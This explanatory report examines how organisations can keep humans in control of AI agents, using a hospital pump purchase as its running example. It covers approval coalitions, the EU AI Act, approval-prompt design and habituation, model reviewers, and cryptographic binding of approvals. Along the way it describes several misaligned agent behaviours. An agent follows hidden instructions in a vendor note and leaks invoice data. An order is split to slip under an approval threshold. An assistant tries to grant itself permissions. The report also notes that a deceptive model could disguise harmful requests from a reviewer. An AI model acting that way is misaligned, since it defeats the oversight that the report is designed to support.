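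Even if the score is accurate, the company still has to decide whether to change the record or the practice. The predecessor's influence doesn't entitle him to approve discounts, so in this case the company should correct the pricing system and find out why staff avoid the new director. In other cases, the practice may be sensible and the written rule out of date. An agent that escalates because the record of authority is unreliable also needs another way to find out whom to ask.

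### The smallest group that can send the order

Accurate records show who should decide, but other people may still be able to act without them. Wu and colleagues' method finds those people by listing every route to an action, including account resets, software updates and emergency overrides. For each route w, the analyst writes down Req(w), the set of trust domains that the route needs. A coalition X, meaning a group of trust domains, is sufficient for the action if:

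Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one feasible route w

A minimal sufficient coalition is a set of trust domains that can cause an action without anyone else's consent, but could not do so if any member were removed. An action can have several such coalitions, and they may differ in size.

In this example, the action is sending the pump order. Managers A and B have separate accounts, and the ordering software sends the order automatically once both approve. The normal route therefore needs {A, B}. But if one administrator can reset both accounts, they can log in as each manager and approve twice. This route needs only {administrator}, so one trust domain is enough, although the log would show two names.

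Wu and colleagues' closest example is a payment that needs approval from two of three people. When the three accounts shared a recovery system, one domain could supply both approvals. When each approver controlled their own account and a separate domain released the money, every minimal coalition contained two approvers and the releasing domain. The hospital could make similar changes:

| Arrangement | Minimal sufficient coalitions |
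|---|---|
| One administrator can reset both managers' accounts | {A, B} and {administrator} |
| Finance must also release the order, from a system it administers itself | {A, B, finance} and {administrator, finance} |
| Finance must release the order, and nobody can reset a manager's account without that manager | {A, B, finance} |

Adding finance prevents the administrator from acting alone, but an order could still go out without either manager knowing. The design enforces the two-manager policy only if every minimal coalition contains both managers, which also requires the restriction on resets. That restriction may leave a manager who loses access unable to approve anything until they prove who they are. Wu and colleagues accept that concentrated control can be a reasonable tradeoff for keeping a system available.

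Besides resetting accounts, the administrator might defeat the gate by raising the $50,000 threshold, forcing the gate to accept every order, or using a maintenance screen that bypasses it. Wu and colleagues test for each separately, because a design can block one and leave the others open.

If the action is forming the contract rather than sending the order, the supplier has to accept too. But its acceptance adds no independent decision if its agent accepts any well-formed order and the hospital's administrator controls everything the agent checks. The supplier acts as a check only if it can recognise a valid approval from the hospital and refuse an order without one.

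Wu and colleagues' examples are models in an unreviewed company preprint, not observations of working systems. In a model of the company's own protocol, the normal route needed five trust domains, but a route that replaced a certificate needed only three. The result depends on which routes are listed, so the method could miss a smaller coalition if someone forgets to include a maintenance screen. The method also can't detect collusion or deference. If manager B reports to manager A and never disagrees with her, the hospital has two trust domains, but manager A may be the only one deciding.

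### What the EU's AI Act requires

The hospital's own rules mostly determine whether it needs two approvers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches duties to "high-risk" systems. These include uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Annex III doesn't list ordinary purchasing, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the pump-buying agent.

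Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

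These provisions let people halt a system, but they don't generally require approval before each action. Article 14 does require confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

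The two-person rule has a broad exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Since police and border authorities are likely users of this technology, the rule's practical effect will depend heavily on how often legislators use the exception. Article 14 doesn't specify who may administer the two people's accounts. An administrator who confirmed a match in both names would break the rule, but only the system's design could prevent this.

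None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for Annex III systems, which include remote biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The duties for Annex I systems start on 2 August 2028.

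Orrick explains that Annex III systems already on the market before the December 2027 date come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The case for meaningful human control

Meaningful human control requires more than a stop button and two named approvers, which an organisation could have without giving anyone much influence over what happens. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the idea to the political debate over autonomous weapons. It is meant to keep people morally responsible and accountable for a system even when nobody operates it directly.

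Calvert takes two conditions, tracking and tracing, from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Tracking requires the system to respond to human reasons and intentions. Tracing requires at least one person to be able to control the system and bear moral responsibility for what it does. The pump order would fail tracking if the managers wanted to relieve a shortage but the agent bought pumps to use up the budget. It would fail tracing if nobody involved understood the purchase well enough to answer for it.

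The main argument for this standard is that it guards against responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and nobody can properly answer for it. The standard also allows for control at a distance. In work on automated driving, for example, the influence of vehicle designers and regulators counts as well as the driver's. The hospital's managers could likewise exert control by setting limits on tubing orders, without approving each one.

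Critics object that the concept has been too vague to apply. Calvert reports that people have interpreted it differently, and that two early commentators, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, criticised its continued use without agreement on what it meant or a clear way to put it into practice. Researchers have since proposed more concrete versions. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini suggest "if-then" rules for weapons, in which the mission, location and task determine what kind of human control is necessary. For automated driving, Calvert and colleagues developed a score for how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. However, spreading control across many people can make it harder to say who should have stopped a particular action.

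### A named approver without real power

A person can satisfy the formal requirements and still be unable to affect the outcome. In *Who May Command?*, Nguyen (2026) writes that a human may "appear in the diagram and hold no meaningful command at all". The approver may not understand the plan, may receive more requests than anyone could examine, or may be asked only after the action has begun.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a related distinction in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies it to AI systems that advise managers. A system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep formal authority. If the purchasing agent leaves out one of four quotations, the managers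 can refuse the three they see but can't choose the fourth.

The company that trained a model may also influence its recommendations. Park tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama, one before and one after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values chosen by its developer. Across 20 scenarios with two options each, the aligned Llama was substantially less able than the earlier version to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the aligned Llama, or more so.

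Park also calculates how far a model must depart from its usual behaviour to reverse a recommendation. If it normally recommends an option with probability p, where p is at least one half, the minimum departure is:

½ ln(1/(2p)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1 − p)))

The result is 0.51 when p is 0.90 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a model that favours one option 99 per cent of the time must move about three times as far as one that favours it 90 per cent of the time. The hospital can change its prompts and workflow, but in Park's model it can't increase the range that the developer's training allows.

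This supports the objection only in part. Park measured what models recommended, not whether managers followed the advice, and a manager who knows the market can still overrule a rigid system. Park also had to infer the effect of training on the commercial models from their behaviour, because no untrained versions were available for comparison.

Nguyen answers the objection by defining command in terms of what a person can do. The person must know what they are delegating and be able to limit its purpose and scope, observe material changes, intervene before an irreversible action, and revoke the delegation at once. The essay is an opinion piece and doesn't test these conditions, but an organisation could check whether they are met. For example, a manager who can't see what the agent is about to buy lacks the necessary knowledge, and one who can't stop the order before the supplier accepts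 it can't intervene in time.

Bucci and Lu argue that when a system acts faster than people can review each step, human control has to come from limits set in advance and a way to interrupt the system. This relieves overloaded approvers, but it shifts the problem to whoever sets the limits. If those people rely on the agent's own account of which purchases are routine, the agent may still have the real authority.

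Nguyen adds that the human's own authority must be legitimate, since a dictatorship can keep its machines under complete human control. Likewise, if the hospital's rules bar staff from deciding on purchases in which they have a financial interest, a manager who owns shares in the supplier has no right to approve the order, even if they understand it fully and have the power to stop it.

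## What the approver sees and decides

A manager with full authority over the pump order can still decide badly if the request leaves out something important. Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions while the agent was running (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

### What a request should show

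A useful request for the pumps would tell the managers six things:

| The approver needs | In the pump order |
|---|---|
| Target | The supplier, its bank account and the wards that will receive the pumps |
| Current state | How many pumps are in stock, under repair and already on order |
| Exact change | 60 pumps of a named model at $3,000 each |
| Consequences | A contract for $180,000 that the hospital can't cancel alone |
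| Alternatives | The other quotations, repairs, or a loan from another site |
| Time | The quotation expires on Friday, and the wards run short in three weeks |

An approver can learn very little from a technically accurate request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever code that script contains. A manager approving a purchase could be equally uninformed if the request showed only a part number and a total.

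The agent usually writes the description of its own action, so a mistaken or manipulated agent can make a dangerous step sound routine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which deals with the software around a model, therefore recommends that this software put its own reason for requesting approval above the agent's description. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution for a model that reviews actions in place of a person. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from what this reviewer reads, because the reviewer did worse with them on a test of unauthorised actions. This finding may not apply to people, since a manager may need an explanation to understand why the wards are short of pumps.

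### One call, a batch or a whole plan

Approving each call gives the approver an exact action to judge but produces many requests. Wang and colleagues estimate that asking a coding agent to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of approval requests. The hospital could instead collect the day's orders into one batch. The manager would then see the total and switch tasks less often, but could miss one bad order among forty good ones.

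An agent can also present a whole plan before it starts, which lets the approver judge the purpose as well as the steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users seem to engage more with plans, although many may reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because they noticed a danger.

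A plan can't include details that depend on later steps. A hospital manager who approves a plan to "replace the pumps that failed inspection" hasn't yet seen the price or the supplier. If no single party could undo the order alone, the hospital would need approval for the plan and then for the finished order.

### The answers on offer

Approving one action can also permit similar actions later. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how users of the company's coding agent can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Users who choose the second option create a standing rule in the middle of other work, often without much thought. In a 16-person study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. When a design offered narrower permissions, such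 as sending email only to one company's addresses, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with the comparison design.

If two managers must approve an order and one changes it from 60 pumps to 40 after the other has approved it, that approval no longer matches the order, so the system should show both managers the new version. A manager who owns shares in the supplier needs a way to pass the request to an eligible colleague without this counting as approval or refusal.

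A refusal can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are built to look for another route after a denial. This helps if the person objected to one tool or file, but it feels like overreach if they objected to the goal. A manager who refuses the pumps should therefore be able to say whether the agent may try another supplier or should stop trying to buy pumps.

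### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Suppose the purchasing agent splits the pump order into four orders of $45,000. Each is below the $50,000 threshold, so none needs two approvers, but together they cost the same $180,000. An approver who saw only one of them would find nothing wrong.

The same problem can occur with information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable, and the action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

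Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor keeps at least the combined ancestry of all the inputs:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

A file's history, L, is the set of sources it descends from. As a precaution, a file inherits an input's history even if the agent copied nothing from that input. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares this history with the user's instructions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. The "unknown" category prevents the monitor from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety.

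The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 16 when it had no memory of those steps, and 51 when the record of events had gaps. Such gaps are a concern for purchases across organisations because the hospital can't record what happens inside the supplier's systems.

Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor as an automatic gate that blocked violations and unknown actions. Forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. But when the record had gaps, blocking every unknown action reduced the completion rate for legitimate work to 76.7 per cent.

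### Four interfaces compared

Hossain and colleagues then tested how people decide. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Every participant made 12 decisions about email, cloud documents or procurement, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

The first interface, a conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect. In the invoice case, it showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether sending it would break the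 instructions.

| Measure | Conventional | Exact details | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
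| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The Brier score measures calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. It averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so a person who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the effect of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower among ledger users than among log users, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Ledger users also decided about five seconds faster, though the interval for that difference only just excluded zero. Both the ledger and the log were much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

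The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Log users and ledger users each approved 7 of 30 such requests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress too much, and that these cases may need a diagram or a step-by-step account.

Hossain and colleagues also warn that the approver has to trust the summary. Every summary in the study was correct, but a confident, wrong one could lead people to approve an action they would have questioned after reading the log. The ledger therefore links each claim to the events behind it and marks any gaps, but they have not yet tested whether reviewers would catch a false summary.

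### A good result that nobody approved

Better information helps a person only if the system asks them for a decision. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete with the OpenClaw agent. The students rated each task from 1 to 5 on measures including success, trust and whether they wanted the agent to ask first.

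| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without checking with them, although most considered the content adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have paused for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which a person accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without their approval. It also occurred when the agent planned a schedule, and eight students were surprised that it had saved a file without telling them.

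The assignment check involved higher stakes than the email, but students felt little need to approve it beforehand. The agent only identified the right file, and students could check its answer before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want a say when an action is irreversible and visible to others, but accept that the tasks differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the cause. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been about quality.

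A larger survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), found a similar wish for control among 289 American adults with experience of AI, although the situations were hypothetical. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting an agent do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final decision.

### How often people say yes

The best field data come from companies that sell coding agents. All three companies discussed below published their figures while promoting a model that reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97 per cent in August 2026. It also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and that 62 per cent of users had either switched them off at some point or chosen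 "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely, and the other 720 would have required a person's approval under the manual setting. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, measured interruptions after introducing a model reviewer. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak reported that about 7 per cent of chats in that mode interrupted the user at least once.

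People may interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with safety. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the two most common reasons were that the person wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent) and that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent).

If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention, researchers have to insert a request that the user ought to refuse.

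### Habituation and automation bias

During coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The company's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Combining the two would have blocked only six more commands than the reviewer did alone.

The results also suggest habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt as it becomes familiar. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also had less to lose than real developers would, because they weren't working on their own projects.

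Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on what a system tells them, even when they are paying attention. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence. Pochampally and colleagues cite Virk and Liu, who found that non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses despite an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes.

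Showing a manager fewer prompts may reduce habituation, but it won't correct automation bias if the manager trusts a summary without checking it. The manager also needs an easy way to compare the summary with the stock records or the supplier's quotation.

### Fewer requests and more unreviewed actions

The more requests a manager receives, the less time there is to review each one. Spending two minutes on each of 200 requests a day would take 6 hours 40 minutes. At the median speed of Hossain and colleagues' ledger users, 200 decisions would take about 1 hour 50 minutes, but those users' decisions had lower stakes than committing a hospital to a $180,000 contract. With 20 requests a day, the manager could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 3 hours 20 minutes.

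Developers also argue that excessive prompts make systems less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users give the agent full access or write broad rules, such as allowing every command that begins with "python". Of the 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved users who had allowed actions without review.

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to let the agent do routine, low-risk work without asking. In its documentation, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first if too many ordinary actions need review. A model can then review the remaining actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, the model reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions outside the sandbox. Of the seven it rejected, the agent found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

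The objection is that 713 actions then took place outside the sandbox without a person seeing them. Model reviewers make mistakes too. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions, the reviewer missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox, and that a deceptive model could make a harmful request look harmless.

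How much harm gets through depends on how many dangerous actions the agent attempts and what share the reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people missed 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands and the automatic reviewer missed 11 per cent. At those rates, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under the automatic reviewer for the same number to get through. But a careful expert who missed only 5 per cent would let fewer through than the automatic reviewer at the same volume. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

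A reviewing model may also lack relevant facts. Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on context that the user never wrote down, which even a perfect model couldn't infer. If only the managers know that a ward is about to close, a model has no basis for rejecting an order of pumps for that ward.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports simulations in which each prompt made the next approval more likely, and the best policy depended on how strong this fatigue was assumed to be. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

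It is reasonable to keep human approval steps where work affects other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional customer story, describes an engineer, Kai, who uses automatic review for all his own code. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking its work himself. The hospital could similarly let its agent compare prices and prepare drafts freely, but require approval before it sends anything to the supplier.

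### When overruling makes the outcome worse

Reviewers can also stop actions that should go ahead. In Hossain and colleagues' study of human reviewers, ledger users refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 of 120 for users of the conventional prompt. Wrongly refusing requests matters more when unsafe requests are rare. If only two of 200 requests were unsafe and ledger users refused at the same rates as in the study, they would stop about 28 legitimate requests and one or two unsafe ones. People who rarely saw an unsafe request might refuse less often, which would block less legitimate work but let more unsafe requests through.

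*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested two language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, as reviewers that could replace an agent's decision as well as reject it. In each task, the agent had to consider seven policies and choose the best one for everyone among those that stayed within a limit protecting one group. When the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones.

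Ali then added an evidence gate, which accepted a replacement only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke the limit and the new one didn't. By design, this protected every correct choice, and on the policy tasks it kept all the exact corrections to choices that broke the limit. However, it also prevented the reviewer from improving a permitted choice that wasn't the best.

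The balance depends on how often the original agent is right. Among choices that respect the limit, let c be the share that are already correct. With Qwen as the reviewer, the gate preserved 88.5 percentage points of accuracy on correct choices and gave up 2.1 points on the others, so it was better overall if:

88.5c > 2.1(1 − c)

This holds when c is above 2.3 per cent. In a second set of tasks, where the models chose public projects within a budget, the reviewers were better at improving weak choices. In these tasks, the gate was worth using only if more than 46.2 per cent of the permitted choices were already correct with Qwen, or 68.3 per cent with Mistral.

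Ali also gave the reviewers explicit options to keep the decision, replace it or pass it on. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions. Neither model passed any case on, so offering that option doesn't ensure that a model will use it.

It would make sense to require evidence of a violation before a model can rewrite the pump order, because a bad rewrite could lead to the wrong equipment being bought. Managers should not need such evidence to refuse the order. They are entitled to refuse without proving a violation, and if they refuse by mistake, the draft stays unsent and they can reconsider it, although the wards may have to wait longer for their pumps.

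## Tying an approval to one action

A manager's approval of 60 pumps is useful only if the hospital's system can match the approval to the order it later sends. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't show what she approved or which version of the rules applied.

### Why a sign-in isn't an approval

Some systems treat proof of identity as if it were consent. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, imagines an agent that is about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system matches an employee's face or fingerprint to a stored template and labels the transfer "human-approved". But a match supports only the first of four separate claims:

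| Claim | Evidence in the pump order | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An enrolled person authenticated | Manager A's fingerprint matches the stored template | Someone replayed an old scan |
| A living person was present | The sensor detects a live finger | She was unlocking her computer for another reason |
| She saw these details | The screen showed 60 pumps, the supplier and $180,000 | She hadn't made a decision yet |
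| She agreed to them | She pressed "approve" on that screen | She misread the order, or someone pressured her |

Gervais cites guidance from NIST, the American standards institute. It requires a deliberate step, such as tapping a button, before a face scan counts as an attempt to authenticate, because a camera may capture a face during ordinary use of a device. Even that tap shows only that the person meant to sign in, not that they agreed to buy pumps.

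A genuine sign-in also doesn't limit what the agent does next. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product developer describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself. If an agent can also press its own "approve" button, the record of approval is worthless. The developer therefore recommends that higher-risk requests require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a security key.

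### From the order to a signature

To tie the managers' approval to the pump order, the hospital's software first writes the order in a fixed form, with the same fields in the same sequence. The form needs rules for dates, decimals, currencies and empty fields, because a computer treats "$180,000" and "180000.00 USD" as different text.

The software then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of that text. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing a single character produces a different one. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Provable Authority* that the text for a payment should at least identify both parties and their accounts, the amount, currency and any fees, and the purpose or invoice. It should also include the payment rail and any details that rail needs, the period in which the payment is valid, a nonce, and the format version.

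The rail is the payment system, such as wire transfer. The nonce is a value used only once, so that two otherwise identical payments have different digests. The pump order would also need the model, quantity, unit price and delivery address.

Next, the software shows each manager the details. Gervais argues that the screen should take them from the same structured description that the system will later enforce. The agent can add its reasons, but it should not be able to change the supplier or the price. Managers sign a digest they can't read, so if the screen shows 60 pumps while the digest covers 80, the signature is technically valid for an order the manager never saw.

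Each manager then signs the digest with a private key, and the system records when the approval expires and that it allows only one order. Just before sending an order, the software that holds the supplier login rebuilds the fixed form from that order and computes the digest again. It sends the order only if the two digests match, both signatures are valid, and the approval has not expired or been used.

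### When the quantity changes

Tsipursky's *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* describes an employee who approves a machinery purchase. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the shipping destination. If the same thing happened at the hospital, the order might grow from 60 pumps to 80 and from $180,000 to $240,000. The managers' signatures would still be genuine but would cover the digest of the smaller order, so the system would block the new order and ask both managers again. Some agent runtimes lack this check and act on outdated approvals.

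An exact digest also blocks harmless changes. If the supplier lowered its price by one dollar, the managers would have to approve the order again. They could instead sign limits, such as "60 pumps at no more than $3,000 each", and the software would check the final order against those limits. Tsipursky wants a new decision only after a material change, so someone has to define in advance which changes are material.

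### Expiry and single use

Tsipursky argues that permission lasting five minutes is easier to audit than permission a user keeps all afternoon. A short expiry also limits the damage if a manager withdraws an approval and the supplier doesn't hear about it in time. However, the hospital's two managers may answer hours apart. Blackburn and colleagues deal with this by separating the approvals from an execution credential, which lasts seconds to minutes and works once. The system issues this credential only after everyone has approved and it has rechecked the policy. The managers' approvals could therefore last until the quotation expires on Friday, while the credential that releases the order lasts a minute.

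Limiting an approval to one use causes trouble when a reply goes missing. The Informed Abstention Framework and Blackburn and colleagues both require the system to look up an unacknowledged order before it submits anything again. In the Biometric Update design, the receiving system recognises an identical retry and returns the original tracking number without creating a second request.

Developers can test these safeguards by tampering with valid approvals. Gervais suggests changing the destination, substituting another file, letting the approval expire, using it twice and presenting it to a different service. Tsipursky would also quietly alter a term of the purchase and measure whether employees notice. Neither reports results from such tests.

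### The payment precedent

European payment law already requires this kind of link. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers "strong customer authentication", which combines at least two of three elements: something the payer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The authentication produces a code that the payment provider may accept only once.

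For remote electronic payments, Article 5 adds "dynamic linking". The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both and become invalid if either changes. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process. The European Commission (2018) did not prescribe a technology, so providers can use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods.

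The word "payee" needs a precise meaning. One question in the European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* is whether the code can be based on only part of the payee's identifier. If it could, the code would not distinguish between two payees who shared that part.

A code of this kind would catch the increase to 80 pumps because the total changes. It wouldn't catch a switch to 45 pumps at $4,000 each, which would also cost $180,000. This limit is reasonable for a payment rule, but the hospital also needs a digest of the whole order.

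The rule for batches is looser. When a payer approves several remote payments together, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. As written, the rule doesn't seem to require the code to fix how much each payee receives. Blackburn and colleagues count a batch approval only if it covers each transaction individually.

The regulation also lets providers skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, within limits on the total value or number of these payments since the payer last used strong authentication. Providers may also skip it for payments to payees on a trusted list, although the payer needs strong authentication to create or change that list. A European hospital might come under a separate exemption for business payment systems, which applies if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure.

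### What the standards leave undecided

Developers can build parts of a bound approval from existing standards. Three of these standards are part of OAuth or build on it. OAuth is a widely used framework for giving software limited access to an account.

| Standard | What it provides | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) | A request to a person on a separate device | How fully the person sees the action |
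| OAuth Rich Authorization Requests | A detailed description of the permission requested | Whether the person may grant it |
| OAuth Token Exchange | A token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for | What that person may delegate |
| Web Authentication (WebAuthn) | A signed response from a registered device | Which business action the person meant to approve |

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies how CIBA works. The purchasing software sends the staff sign-in service a request that identifies the manager. The service returns a request number with an expiry time and contacts the manager, usually on her phone. If she agrees, the software receives tokens that give it access. The OpenID Foundation has adapted this process for payments at places such as fuel stations, where customers don't use their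 own browser.

CIBA can show a "binding message" on both devices so that the person can tell that they are handling the same transaction. The message is optional and should be short (the specification's example is "W4SCT"), so it is poorly suited to the details of a pump order. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires the message and uses it to state the request's purpose in readable words. When the message is a code, users may also approve without comparing it across the two devices. According to Gervais, this is why NIST no longer accepts sign-in prompts that ask users to compare codes and approve.

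The software can redeem each CIBA request number only once, but the tokens it receives may remain valid afterwards. They can include a refresh token, which the software can use to get new access tokens. A single approval could therefore lead to several orders unless the ordering system enforces its own limit.

Rich Authorization Requests can narrow the permission to one order, and Token Exchange can show that the agent placed it on the manager's behalf. But the hospital still has to decide what the manager may delegate, and the system that receives the order has to enforce that decision.

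W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) provides the signature. A server sends a random challenge to an authenticator, such as a phone or security key. The user touches it, enters a PIN or provides a fingerprint, and the authenticator signs a response. W3C describes this as proof of the user's "presence and consent", but in an ordinary sign-in the user consents only to signing in. The hospital's server could link each challenge to the digest of one order. But if the authenticator has no display, the manager has to rely on the computer's screen, where malicious software could show her the wrong order.

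A draft web standard, Secure Payment Confirmation, reduces this risk for payments. The browser displays the payment details, and the bank or other verifier checks that the signed data match the transaction it expects.

IBM announced a combination of these techniques with Auth0 and Yubico in 2026. For a high-risk action, CIBA sends the approver a description of the action, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor, and the approver taps a physical key. IBM claims that this provides non-repudiation, meaning proof that a specific person authorised the action. The announcement gives no measurements. A tap alone can't provide that proof, because anyone holding the key could touch it. The system also has to verify the user, tie the signature to the transfer and display the details correctly.

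### Guarded Commits: tested on past records

Bindschaedler and colleagues place the final check in an "adapter", the only component that holds the credential for the irreversible action. The adapter reads a log of approvals that nobody can rewrite, and acts only if four conditions hold:

- The workflow passed through the required approval on the route it actually took.
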